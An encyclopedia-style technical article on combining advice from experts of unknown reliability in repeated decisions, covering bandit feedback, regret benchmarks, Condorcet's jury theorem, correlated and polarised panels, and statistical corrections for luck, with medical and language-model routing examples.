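# Learning from experts of unknown reliability: combining unequal, correlated and polarised advice in repeated decisions

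## The decision problem and its terms

Decision-making with expert advice is a problem in statistics and machine learning in which someone makes repeated decisions, hears several advisers before each one, and does not know at the start which of them to believe. The decision-maker learns who is reliable only by seeing how the decisions turn out. A hospital committee that consults the same specialists about one patient after another faces this problem, and so does a company that puts every incoming question to several AI models and must act on one answer.

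Researchers treat the problem as a branch of the *multi-armed bandit*, a model of a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Much of the vocabulary comes from this model. An *arm* is one of the K options open at each decision. An *expert* is any source of advice, human or machine, and can be worse than a coin toss. The N experts make up the *panel*. The *learner* is the person or program that hears the advice, acts and sees the result. Each decision is a *round*, and there are T rounds.

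### One round, step by step

Suppose a clinic sees a long stream of patients with the same complaint and can offer each of them one of several treatments. Four doctors advise on every patient, and a coordinator, the learner, decides. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, set out a protocol that fits this case closely:

1. A patient arrives, and the doctors examine the patient and the medical record.
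2. Each doctor gives advice about the available treatments.
3. The coordinator picks one treatment on the strength of that advice.
4. The patient improves or does not, and the coordinator records the outcome as a reward, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. The coordinator revises the rule for turning advice into choices, and the next patient arrives.

The coordinator does not need to see the patient, only the doctors' advice. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) likewise assumes that the learner knows each situation only through the experts' recommendations. The method can therefore be used when a doctor can read a case that would be hard to turn into data for an algorithm. But if one doctor is excellent with children and poor with the elderly, a learner who sees only the advice cannot tell whether the patient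 is a child or an elderly person.

The protocol also does not specify how the experts acquired their knowledge. The learner takes the experts as they are, which is usually the only option with human advisers or an AI model that another company controls. This differs from boosting, a family of machine-learning methods that also combines weak predictors, where the learner trains the predictors itself.

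### Three forms of advice

Advice can be a single recommendation, such as "give this patient drug X". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses this form, with each expert naming one arm per round. Advice in this form is easy to collect but doesn't show how close the expert thought the options were.

In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe, each expert supplies a probability distribution over the arms, say 70 percent on drug X, 20 percent on Y and 10 percent on Z. These are the probabilities with which the expert recommends choosing each drug, not forecasts of how likely each drug is to work.

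The third form of advice is a forecast of that kind. Each expert gives every arm a score that estimates the reward it would bring, such as 0.80 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0.30 for Z. Abels and colleagues use scores, as does *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023), where each round's advice forms a table with a row for every expert and a column for every arm.

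A learner can turn scores into a recommendation by taking the arm with the highest score, but it cannot recover the scores from a recommendation, and the lost information can change the decision. Suppose two doctors each score drug X at 0.55 and drug Y at 0.50, while a third scores X at 0.20 and Y at 0.90. A vote on recommendations picks X, two to one, but the average score is 0.43 for X and 0.63 for Y. Whether the average deserves more trust than the vote depends on whether the third doctor knows something the others don't or just tends to give extreme scores, which the learner cannot tell from a single round.

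Advice can also take a form in between, such as the ranked list of possible diagnoses that physicians often give. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined such lists in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They gave a diagnosis full credit for first place, half for second, a third for third and so on, then weighted each source by its past accuracy.

### What the learner sees afterwards

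Under *full feedback*, the learner finds out after each round how every arm would have done. In Slivkins's example, an investor buys one stock in the morning and can see the price changes of all the others in the evening. Under *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. For example, a news site that shows a reader one headline finds out whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Some cases fall in between, such as a shop that sells a song at one price and can infer that the customer would also have bought it for less.

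Medicine has both kinds. If a later biopsy settles a diagnosis, the coordinator can mark every doctor's answer right or wrong. But if the question is which of two drugs to give, the patient receives only one, and the coordinator doesn't learn how the other would have worked.

Bandit feedback forces the learner to *explore*, that is, to try options that do not currently look best. Suppose drug X helps 70 percent of patients and drug Y helps 50 percent. A coordinator tries each once and from then on always gives the drug with the better record. There is a 15 percent chance (0.3 × 0.5) that X fails its trial and Y succeeds. X's observed success rate is then zero and Y's can never fall to zero, so the coordinator prescribes the worse drug forever and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Under full feedback the coordinator would eventually correct it, because results for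 X would keep coming in whether or not anyone received it.

The same problem arises with experts. Each outcome gives direct evidence about the advice of every doctor who recommended the drug given, but not about the advice of the others. A doctor who loses the coordinator's trust early through bad luck may therefore never get the chance to regain it unless the coordinator deliberately follows some doubtful advice. When the arms are treatments, this exploration can harm patients. Slivkins notes that the original application of bandit models was the design of medical trials that gather useful data while limiting harm to patients.

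### Regret

To judge a learner, researchers compare its total reward with the total that some benchmark would have earned over the same rounds. The difference is the *regret*:

Regret(T) = B(T) − [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]

Here B(T) is the benchmark's total reward over T rounds and r(t) is the reward the learner receives in round t. If the benchmark would have cured 800 of 1,000 patients and the coordinator cures 740, the regret is 60. Regret is negative when the learner beats the benchmark.

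Some regret is unavoidable because the learner begins in ignorance, so what matters is how fast it grows. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner is still losing as much per round at the end as at the beginning. If it grows like the square root of T, then (ignoring constants) it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the learner catches up with the benchmark B. B may be the best single expert, the best possible choice in every round or something else, and a method can do very well against one benchmark and poorly against another.

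### Condorcet's theorem

The case for listening to a panel rests on a result that Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the result's two conditions in modern form. *Competence* means that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that it is above one half. *Independence* means that learning whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold and the number of voters is kept odd, the probability that the majority is right rises towards one as the group grows.

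The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, so the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. The number needed depends heavily on individual skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, voters who are each right with probability 0.6 need a group of 17 before the majority is right more than 80 percent of the time. At 0.55 they need 71, and at 0.51 they need 1,771. Below one half the effect reverses, and each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

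Real doctors' diagnoses show some of this effect. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) pooled independent diagnoses of online cases into weighted lists. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy increased with group size up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists were also more accurate than individual specialists.

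### A small panel

A toy case lets readers check claims by hand. Each round has two options, exactly one of which is right. Four independent experts advise the learner. A is right with probability 0.8, B and C with probability 0.7 each, and D with probability 0.2. The learner does not know these figures. Since exactly one option is right, a learner who sees its own choice fail also knows that the other would have succeeded, so bandit feedback gives as much information here as full feedback. This would not be true with three options, or with treatments that work only some of the time.

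A majority of A, B and C is right with probability 0.826, the sum of the probabilities that all three are right (0.392) and that exactly two are (0.434). This is a little better than A alone, as one would hope from Condorcet's jury theorem. If D also votes and a coin toss breaks ties, the probability falls to 0.668. D is in one sense as informative as A, because someone who knew D's record could do the opposite of what D recommends and be right 80 percent of the time, but the learner doesn't know that record in round one.

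### Unequal quality

D is an extreme case of a common difficulty. A plain vote counts every expert equally, which makes sense only if they are about equally good. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) used data from 13 chiropractors and radiologists who each read the same 300 images of the lower spine for signs of serious disease. At every group size from three to nine, the majority beat the average member in all 250 simulated groups, on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

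Outperforming the average member is easier than outperforming the best one, however. Kurvers and colleagues also cite earlier research on visual perception, and on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, in which groups whose members had similar ability outperformed their best member, while groups whose members had very unequal ability did worse than their best member alone. A coordinator with one outstanding doctor and several mediocre ones may therefore do better to follow the outstanding one. But identifying that doctor is hard early in a series, when a lucky doctor can have the same record as a good one.

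### Correlated errors

In the example of A, B and C, C might simply copy B. Each would still have the accuracy stated above, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the copying. But B and C would outvote A whenever they disagreed with A, so the majority would always match B. Its accuracy would fall from 0.826 to 0.7, which is lower than A's alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because voters may share causes such as the same evidence, training or noisy room. Four doctors who read the same blurred scan in separate offices may all miss the same fracture. Shared causes also limit the benefit of adding voters. In theory, votes can be made independent by considering only cases with the same scan, history and working conditions, but some of those cases will be misleading, and most doctors will be wrong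 about them more often than right. The competence condition then fails, and a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

Language models offer an unusually clear example because researchers can ask many of them identical questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered an item wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of items. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. On a four-option question, two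 models that erred at random would choose the same wrong answer about a third of the time. The same paper found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, which is a problem for anyone building a panel from the top performers.

An adviser's value to a panel depends partly on what the other members already know, so mixing kinds of expert can help. Zöller and colleagues compared physicians with five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer systems have since overtaken. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician still named it in 30 to 38 percent of cases. Adding even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, generally improved a group of physicians slightly.

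### Division into camps

Sometimes the panel splits into *camps*, groups whose members tend to err together but whose errors have little to do with those of the other groups. A panel with two or more camps is *polarised*. Suppose seven doctors of one school always agree and are right 60 percent of the time, while three doctors of another always agree and are right 80 percent of the time. The ten doctors in effect give only two opinions, and a majority vote always follows the larger, less reliable school, so it is right 60 percent of the time.

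Medical specialties can produce something like this. In the survey *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, urologists and radiation oncologists judged the same scenarios of men who had had surgery for prostate cancer. The oncologists were more likely to recommend radiotherapy for every pathological feature examined, by an average of 27 percentage points. Yet both groups commonly recommended it for some high-risk patients, such as those whose cancer had reached the seminal vesicles. A coordinator who saw mostly such patients would not notice that the specialties formed two camps.

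Doctors' medical judgements can also divide along political lines. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, surveyed critical care physicians in the United States and found that conservatives were about five times as likely as their liberal and moderate colleagues to say they would give hydroxychloroquine to a hypothetical COVID-19 patient. The physicians' beliefs were less polarised than the general public's, but the split remained after the researchers controlled for age, clinical specialty, local politics and many other factors. Preference for a partisan cable news channel explained part of the split, but the way doctors engaged with scientific research did not differ by ideology.

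Both surveys recorded what doctors would recommend, not what happened to patients. They show that camps form among trained people looking at the same case. A coordinator also needs data on outcomes to learn which camp to believe, or whether each is right about a different sort of patient.

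## Which benchmarks to compare against: best, worst, random and combined

A learner's regret depends on the benchmark used to measure it. Suppose a coordinator advised by the small panel of A, B, C and D makes the right choice in 820 of 1,000 rounds. Always following A, the best expert, would give about 800 right choices, so the coordinator's regret against A is −20. Its regret is 44 against the best way of combining all four experts and 180 against a policy that never errs.

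### Seven benchmarks on one panel

The table lists the common benchmarks, with the expected share of rounds in which each would choose correctly on this panel.

| Benchmark | What it does in each round | Share right | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst expert | Follows D | 0.2 | How costly is trusting the wrong person? |
| Random action | Picks an option by lottery, without advice | 0.5 | Does the learner use any information at all? |
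| Random expert | Draws an expert by lottery and obeys | 0.6 | Is learning better than trusting someone blindly? |
| Equal vote | Counts one vote each and tosses a coin for ties | 0.668 | Is a record of past outcomes worth keeping? |
| Best expert | Follows A | 0.8 | Has the learner found out whom to trust? |
| Best combination | Applies the best fixed weighting of all four | 0.864 | Has the learner used everything the advice contains? |
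| Optimal policy | Picks the right option | 1 | How far is the learner from perfection? |

The random expert's value is the average of the four accuracies, (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.6. A coordinator who knows nothing about the doctors can achieve it by drawing a name at random before each patient. If this value is lower than that of choosing actions at random, following a randomly drawn doctor is worse than ignoring the doctors.

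*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) calculates the accuracy of an equal vote by adding the probability that more than half the experts are right to half the probability that exactly half are. On this panel, the two probabilities are 0.479 and 0.378, which gives an accuracy of 0.668. When experts give scores instead of votes, the equivalent method is to choose the arm with the highest average score. Neither method needs past outcomes, so a learner who cannot beat them has gained nothing from recording those outcomes.

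The accuracy of the "best combination" is defined only once the researcher specifies which combinations are allowed. Liu and Etesami consider committees, in which some experts get one vote each and the rest get none. They prove that the best committee always consists of the most accurate experts down to some cut-off, which leaves four candidates to check here. The best of the four is the majority vote of A, B and C, with an accuracy of 0.826. Adding only B to A lowers the accuracy from 0.8 to 0.75, because a coin toss settles every disagreement. Liu and Etesami also consider weighted votes with no negative weights, and the best of those reaches the same 0.826 on this panel. Reaching the 0.864 in the table requires a negative weight on D, so that D's vote counts against the option D recommends. If both options are equally likely to be right in any round, no rule based only on the four recommendations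 can do better.

When experts give scores, Abels and colleagues define the best combination as the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the weighted score and the true reward. These weights do not always earn the most. The reward depends only on which arm has the highest weighted score, so weights that give inaccurate estimates for every arm can still earn the most if they rank the arms correctly.

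### Regret to the best expert and regret to the optimal policy

Most of the theory measures regret against the best expert. A simple identity connects this to regret against the optimal policy:

Regret to the optimal policy = regret to the best expert + (optimal policy's total − best expert's total)

Learning can shrink the first term on the right, but the term in brackets depends only on the panel and the task. Here it is 0.2 per round, or 2,000 after 10,000 rounds. If the coordinator soon settles on A for good, expected regret to the best expert stops growing, while regret to the optimal policy rises by 0.2 with every patient. Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per round tends to zero. An algorithm can therefore be no-regret against the best expert even if a fifth of patients get the wrong treatment.

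The two regrets are equal only if the term in brackets is zero, which means that some expert picks the truly best arm in every round. The literature usually makes a slightly stronger assumption, called *realizability*. As Abels and colleagues state it, some expert's scores equal the true expected reward of every arm in every situation. An expert who scored every arm at half its true value would violate this condition but still always choose the best arm.

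Abels and colleagues think realizability is unlikely in real problems, especially with small panels of people. Without it, even the best expert or the best weighting leaves some error, which they call *misspecification*. This error is never larger for the best weighting than for the best expert, since a weighting can put all its weight on one expert.

There is still a good case for using the best expert as a benchmark, because the coordinator could have matched that expert and cannot fairly be blamed for the ignorance of the whole panel. The drawback is that the benchmark depends on who is on the panel. Suppose a coordinator is right in 750 of 1,000 rounds and A, the best expert, is right in 800. The regret is 50. If A retires, the best remaining expert is right in 700, and the coordinator still manages 750, the regret becomes −50, although the patients fare exactly as before.

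The choice of benchmark doesn't affect which of two methods ranks higher on the same panel and rounds, because both totals are compared with the same benchmark. It matters when judging whether either method did well, or when comparing results from different panels. Some algorithms have guarantees against two benchmarks at once.

### The "any expert right" oracle

Research on language models often uses an eighth benchmark, an oracle that looks at all the models' answers and picks a correct one whenever there is one. Readers can easily mistake it for the optimal policy or the best expert. It appears in work on *routing*, in which a program sends each question to one of several models. *SeLMRoute* (2026) compares its router with this "Oracle", a "Random Router" (the random expert) and "Best Single" (the best expert).

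On the small panel the oracle's value is 0.986, since all four experts are wrong together in only 1.4 percent of rounds. This high value is weak evidence of what the experts know. With four advisers who tossed coins, the oracle would still score 0.94, because at least one of them would be right in 15 rounds out of 16.

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) analyses the problem for models whose answers to the same question vary between attempts. A router must choose a model before seeing the answers, whereas the oracle chooses afterwards. In Chen's example, ten models each have an independent 10 percent chance of being right. Any router is then right 10 percent of the time, but the oracle scores 65 percent. The gap is smaller in real cases. Chen used 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models to estimate how far the oracle exceeds a router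 that knows every model's true chance of success on every question. If the models' answers are independent, the difference is 0.4 percentage points on school arithmetic, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science.

A large gap between the best expert and the oracle can therefore have two causes. The experts may have complementary knowledge that a better learner could exploit, or their successes may be unpredictable. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, distinguish these by asking how much a router could gain from the information it has before any model answers. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the best of their eight models was right on 60.7 percent of questions, and at least one model was right on 91.3 percent. The routers they tested recovered only a small part of such gaps. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) attributes the gap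 mainly to routers' failure to identify the model that would have been right. It is unclear whether better routers could fix this because, as Shihab and colleagues point out, neither a wide gap nor a weak router shows whether the question itself contains enough information to identify that model.

### What "random" means

The value of acting at random depends on how the arms' values are distributed. If exactly one of K arms is right, as in a multiple-choice question, choosing uniformly at random succeeds with probability 1/K. If the arms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it earns 1/2 on average, however many arms there are. Abels and colleagues simulate both kinds of task with 4 to 128 arms. Over that range, the value of random choice falls from 0.25 to 0.008 in the first kind and stays at 0.5 in the second.

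The best achievable reward also depends on the number of arms, K. In the evenly spread case, the probability that all K arms lie below some value x is x^K, so the best arm is worth K/(K + 1) on average. The optimal policy therefore earns 0.8 with four arms and 0.992 with 128. A learner who earns 0.75 is close to perfect in the first task and about halfway between chance and perfection in the second. The summary plots of Abels and colleagues average raw rewards across different K. This is fair to the competing methods, which all face the same mixture of tasks, but it doesn't show how close any of them came to the best possible result on a given task.

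A uniform lottery can also be too easy a test. If drug X is the better of two drugs for nine patients in ten, prescribing X to everyone succeeds 90 percent of the time without any advice, whereas the lottery succeeds half the time. Weather forecasters have long compared their work with such simple rules. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023), a paper on a common score for spatial forecasts, recommends either a truly random reference or simple baselines such as climatology (the long-run average) and persistence (assuming the weather will stay as it is). In one of its examples, a forecast passes the customary reference score for skill even though its correlation with the observed weather is substantially negative, but it fails against the random reference.

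One run of a random policy gives a poor estimate of its value. *Worse than Random* (2026), which tests methods for choosing which variables in a data set to keep, concludes that a single random selection is unreliable and that researchers need the mean and standard deviation over many. In 100 rounds of the two-option panel, a coin typically gets 50 right, give or take 5. An exact value such as 1/K is better when one is available.

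A random policy can also be included as one of the experts. Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts*, require one expert who recommends every arm with probability 1/K. Their proofs depend on this expert, and it also fixes a weakness of the best-expert benchmark. If the panel consists of four saboteurs who are each right 20 percent of the time, a learner who is right 30 percent of the time has negative regret, even though it does much worse than a coin flip. Adding the uniform expert raises the benchmark to 50 percent, and the learner's regret becomes positive.

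### Rescaled scores

Because the floor and the ceiling both vary between tasks, researchers often put results on a common scale:

Score = (learner − random action) / (optimal policy − random action)

Random action scores 0, the optimal policy scores 1, and anything worse than random scores below 0. In the evenly spread task, the learner that earns 0.75 scores 0.83 with four arms and 0.51 with 128. On the small panel, the worst expert scores −0.6, the random expert 0.2, the equal vote 0.34, the best expert 0.6 and the best combination 0.73.

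Research on video-game-playing programs uses a similar scale. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a human player's score where our scale uses the optimal policy's, so 1 means human level and higher values mean better than human. On our scale, 1 is the best that anyone could do, so a learner can exceed it only by luck.

The scale becomes unreliable when the options barely differ. Suppose two treatments work for 52 and 50 percent of patients. Choosing at random succeeds for 51 percent and the optimal policy for 52, so the denominator is one percentage point. A one-point error in measuring the learner's success rate then moves the score by a full unit, the whole distance from random to optimal. Shihab and colleagues treat the fraction of the oracle gap that a router recovers as a secondary measure for the same reason. They add that any interval around such a fraction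 must allow for uncertainty in the denominator as well as the numerator.

The top of the scale may also be out of reach. On the small panel, a learner that makes the best possible use of the four recommendations scores 0.73. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) makes a similar distinction for forecasts, where a score of 1 requires perfect foresight and a lower, sharper limit applies to the best forecast from the available information. Outside simulations and labelled data sets, nobody may know what the optimal policy would have earned.

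Negative scores are harder to compare than positive ones, because the score for total failure moves closer to zero as the number of arms grows. With one right arm out of K, a learner who is always wrong scores −1/(K − 1), which is −1 with two arms, −0.33 with four and almost zero with 128.

A few extreme values can also dominate an average of scores over several tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), an early test suite of video games, reports that one learning method looked far superior on average entirely because of a single game, Zaxxon, and that the median was less sensitive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, or the "optimality gap", the average amount by which results fall short of a target such as 1. For a clinic, the optimality gap seems safer because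 the interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the results, where a method's occasional bad failures would appear.

### The truly best expert and the luckiest one

So far A's accuracy of 0.8 has served as a known fact. In practice there is only a record, and the expert with the best record need not be the best expert. Kitagawa and Rowley (2024), in *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning*, keep the two apart with two definitions:

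Empirical regret = (highest total reward of any expert over these T rounds) − (learner's total)

Regret = (T × highest expected reward per round of any expert) − (learner's total)

The benchmark in the upper line is the best expert in hindsight, and the benchmark in the lower line is the expert who is best on average over all the cases that might have come up. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* draws the same distinction for arms and shows that regret in hindsight is, on average, at least as large as regret to the truly best arm. Because of random fluctuations, no method can in general guarantee regret in hindsight below the order of the square root of T after T rounds, while regret to the truly best arm can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. Leaving constants aside, that is 100 against about 9 after 10,000 rounds.

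The extreme case is a panel that knows nothing. Suppose 32 experts toss coins over two options, independently of one another. All have a true accuracy of 0.5, but some will be lucky. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give an exact formula for how lucky. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of T rounds right, the probability that all N guessers do so is F(k) raised to the power N. The expected score of the apparent best is then

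(1/T) × the sum over k from 0 to T of k × [F(k)^N − F(k − 1)^N]

For 32 coin-tossers this gives the following values, and the apparent worst mirrors the apparent best.

| Rounds | Apparent best | Apparent worst | True accuracy of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

After 100 rounds, the best expert in hindsight has about 60 right answers. Any learner can expect 50, so its regret is about 10 even though the panel had nothing to teach it. The bias is smaller if the experts copy one another. If all 32 followed the same coin, their records would be identical and the apparent best would be right half the time on average.

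Luck can also hide real differences. On the small panel, B or C finishes strictly ahead of A in about a third of all ten-round runs. Suppose B has nine right answers out of ten and the coordinator decides to follow B from then on. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of companies that test several versions of a product and launch the winner, distinguishes three errors in such a decision. The disappointment is 0.2, because B's record is 0.9 and its true accuracy is 0.7. The overestimate of the best is 0.1, because the highest true accuracy on the panel is A's 0.8. The regret is 0.1 per round, because B's true accuracy is that far below A's. The disappointment minus the overestimate of the best always equals the regret. A correction aimed at one of the three can therefore leave another unchanged or make it worse.

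Hindsight is still a valid standard. If patients or diseases change in ways that no stable probability describes, an expert has no fixed true accuracy, so experts can only be compared on the rounds actually played. Under bandit feedback, though, the record of those rounds is incomplete, and the coordinator can only estimate what is missing.

### Correcting for luck

In a simulation, the researcher sets the experts' accuracies and can use the true values as benchmarks. With real data, the simplest remedy is to name the best expert on some rounds and measure that expert on others. The best of the 32 coin-tossers scores 0.60 on the first 100 rounds and, on average, 0.50 on the next 100. Shihab and colleagues use half of each data set to choose the best language model and the other half to test it. Splitting the data leaves less for each step. *Cross-fitting* recovers some of the loss by swapping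 the halves and averaging the results. In a long series of decisions, the natural split is between earlier and later rounds, though this assumes that the experts do not change in between.

When there is too little data to set some aside for testing, Yauney and Mimno suggest comparing the apparent best expert with the best of an equal number of random guessers. They tried up to 200 prompts on each of six language models and kept the most accurate prompt. In 255 of 288 experiments that prompt beat ordinary chance, but in 56 of those 255 it did no better than the best random guesser would have. Their formula for this benchmark treats the guessers as independent, so the benchmark is too high for a panel whose errors are strongly correlated.

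*Shrinkage* pulls each expert's record towards the panel average, and pulls harder when the records are short or the experts seem alike. Suppose the apparent best expert has a record of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05, the panel average is 0.50, and the experts' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.05. Shrinkage then moves the estimate for that expert halfway to the average, to 0.55. If the experts' true accuracies did not differ at all, it would move the estimate all the way to 0.50. Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage can undervalue an expert who is far better than the rest, and that with few experts, the differences between them can be estimated only roughly.

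A confidence interval for the apparent best expert must also allow for the selection. For an expert with 60 right answers out of 100, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70, which makes chance look barely plausible. But if that expert was picked as the best of 32, the score is more likely to be high by luck. Dividing the permitted 5 percent error among all 32 experts widens the interval to roughly 0.45 to 0.75. Shihab and colleagues apply this correction to the gap between the best model and the oracle. On a set of school science questions, the interval that ignored the selection ran from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points, and the corrected one ran from 1.6 to 18.1, which still excludes zero but comes much closer to it.

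Meng and colleagues offer a comparable safeguard for a learner under bandit feedback. Their algorithm gives each expert a weight that rises with estimated reward, and also computes a threshold for each. If the logarithm of one expert's weight exceeds another's by more than the first expert's threshold, then with high probability the first had the higher expected total reward over the run, but a smaller difference does not establish which expert ranks higher.

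Choosing whom to follow and estimating how good that person is can require different methods. In simulations with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that picking the one with the higher observed average, using all the data and no correction, kept regret lowest. Cross-fitting gave the best estimate of the chosen treatment's true value when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected average did best when they differed widely. A coordinator can therefore use the full record to choose a doctor and still report a corrected estimate of that doctor's reliability.

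### Uses and limits of the worst expert

The worst expert's accuracy is the least that a coordinator can expect from following one person throughout. A method that does no better has failed. Doing better proves little, since a coin flip beats D by 30 percentage points on the small panel. A method can also do worse than the worst expert. If everyone on a panel is right 80 percent of the time, a learner who ignores the advice and guesses between two options does much worse than every member.

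The gap in accuracy between the best and worst experts shows how much depends on knowing whom to trust. On the small panel it is 0.6. If the gap is close to zero, there is little point in searching for the best adviser, although combining several may still help. The best and worst accuracies don't show how accurate the other experts are. A panel with accuracies of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same best and worst as A, B, C and D, but its random expert scores 0.35 instead of 0.6.

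Accuracy well below chance can also indicate usable knowledge. Always choosing the opposite of what D recommends would match A's accuracy. The gain is smaller with more than two options. If an expert always recommends a wrong arm out of four, ruling out that arm and guessing among the other three succeeds a third of the time.

The worst expert's record, like the best expert's, can be due to luck. The worst of the 32 coin-tossers has a record of about 0.40 after 100 rounds, so reversing that expert's advice would have scored about 0.60. Over the next 100 rounds, reversing it scores 0.50 on average. The same precautions therefore apply as for the best expert. When runs are short, the gap between the best and worst expert of each run, which Abels and colleagues plot, is partly noise. Adding an expert worse than all the others to a panel also increases every learner's lead over the worst expert,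 even if the learner's decisions don't improve.

### Which benchmarks to report

Researchers should report random action and the equal vote as the levels to beat, the best expert as the main target, and the optimal policy as the ceiling wherever the data reveal it. If the method combines advice, they should also report the best combination and state which weights are allowed. They should choose the best expert on separate rounds, or use the true accuracies if they are known, and give the number of experts, arms and rounds alongside the raw rewards. The worst expert belongs in the description of the panel.

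## Measuring how good and how independent the experts are

A coordinator can estimate each doctor's accuracy from that doctor's own record, but has to compare two doctors' records round by round to see whether they tend to fail on the same patients. Both estimates need more data than people usually expect.

### Telling two experts apart

Suppose one doctor is right 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and both advise on the same patients. If their errors are independent, the difference between their results in a single round has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.45. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference between two equally good experts (the significance level) and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The number of rounds required is then

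T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference in one round) / (difference in accuracy)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that match those two choices. Here T is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350. A clinic with 20 such patients a week would need four months.

| True accuracies | Rounds if errors are independent | Rounds if errors have a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
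| 0.8 and 0.7 | 290 | 175 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 350 | 210 |
| 0.7 and 0.65 | 1,370 | 820 |
| 0.7 and 0.69 | 33,300 | 20,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. At 20 patients a week, telling an accuracy of 0.70 from one of 0.69 would take more than 30 years, but confusing those two doctors would lose only one right answer in a hundred. Comparing more experts also takes longer. Nine experts form 36 pairs, and dividing the 5 percent among them raises the number of rounds needed from 350 to about 730.

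Correlated errors make ranking easier, because the coordinator learns which doctor is better only from rounds in which one is right and the other is wrong. If the weaker doctor errs whenever the stronger one does, and in another 10 percent of rounds, about 70 rounds are enough. Saad and Blanchard (2021), in *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice*, prove a similar result for numerical forecasts. For a given gap in quality, the closer two experts' forecasts are to each other, the fewer shared rounds are needed to show which expert is worse, down to a minimum that depends on the gap.

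These figures apply when each round reveals whether both doctors were right. Under bandit feedback with three or more drugs, a round often doesn't reveal this, so the coordinator needs more patients.

When outcomes are missing, marking the experts against the answers of one trusted expert can give biased scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this method by using one language model to mark others. It overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, because shared mistakes counted as right answers, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In some cases the overstatement was especially large for models from the same company as the marking model.

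### The error covariance matrix

Let an expert's error be 1 in a round where the expert is wrong and 0 where the expert is right. The *covariance* of two experts' errors is

Cov(i, j) = P(both wrong) − P(i wrong) × P(j wrong)

It is zero if their errors are independent and positive if they are wrong together more often than chance would produce. The *error covariance matrix* is the table of these values for every pair of experts. Its diagonal holds each expert's own variance, p(1 − p) for an expert who is wrong with probability p. For the small panel of A, B, C and D, it looks like this:

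| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

If C copies B, the two entries that pair B with C change from 0 to 0.21 and the other entries stay the same. A and D have the same variance because an expert who is wrong 80 percent of the time is as predictable as one who is right 80 percent of the time. The coordinator therefore needs the accuracies as well as the matrix.

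Dividing a covariance by the two experts' standard deviations gives the error correlation, which is 1 for B and its copy. When experts give scores, the error is the score minus the actual reward. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* calculated error correlations this way for 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, with a human rating in place of the reward.

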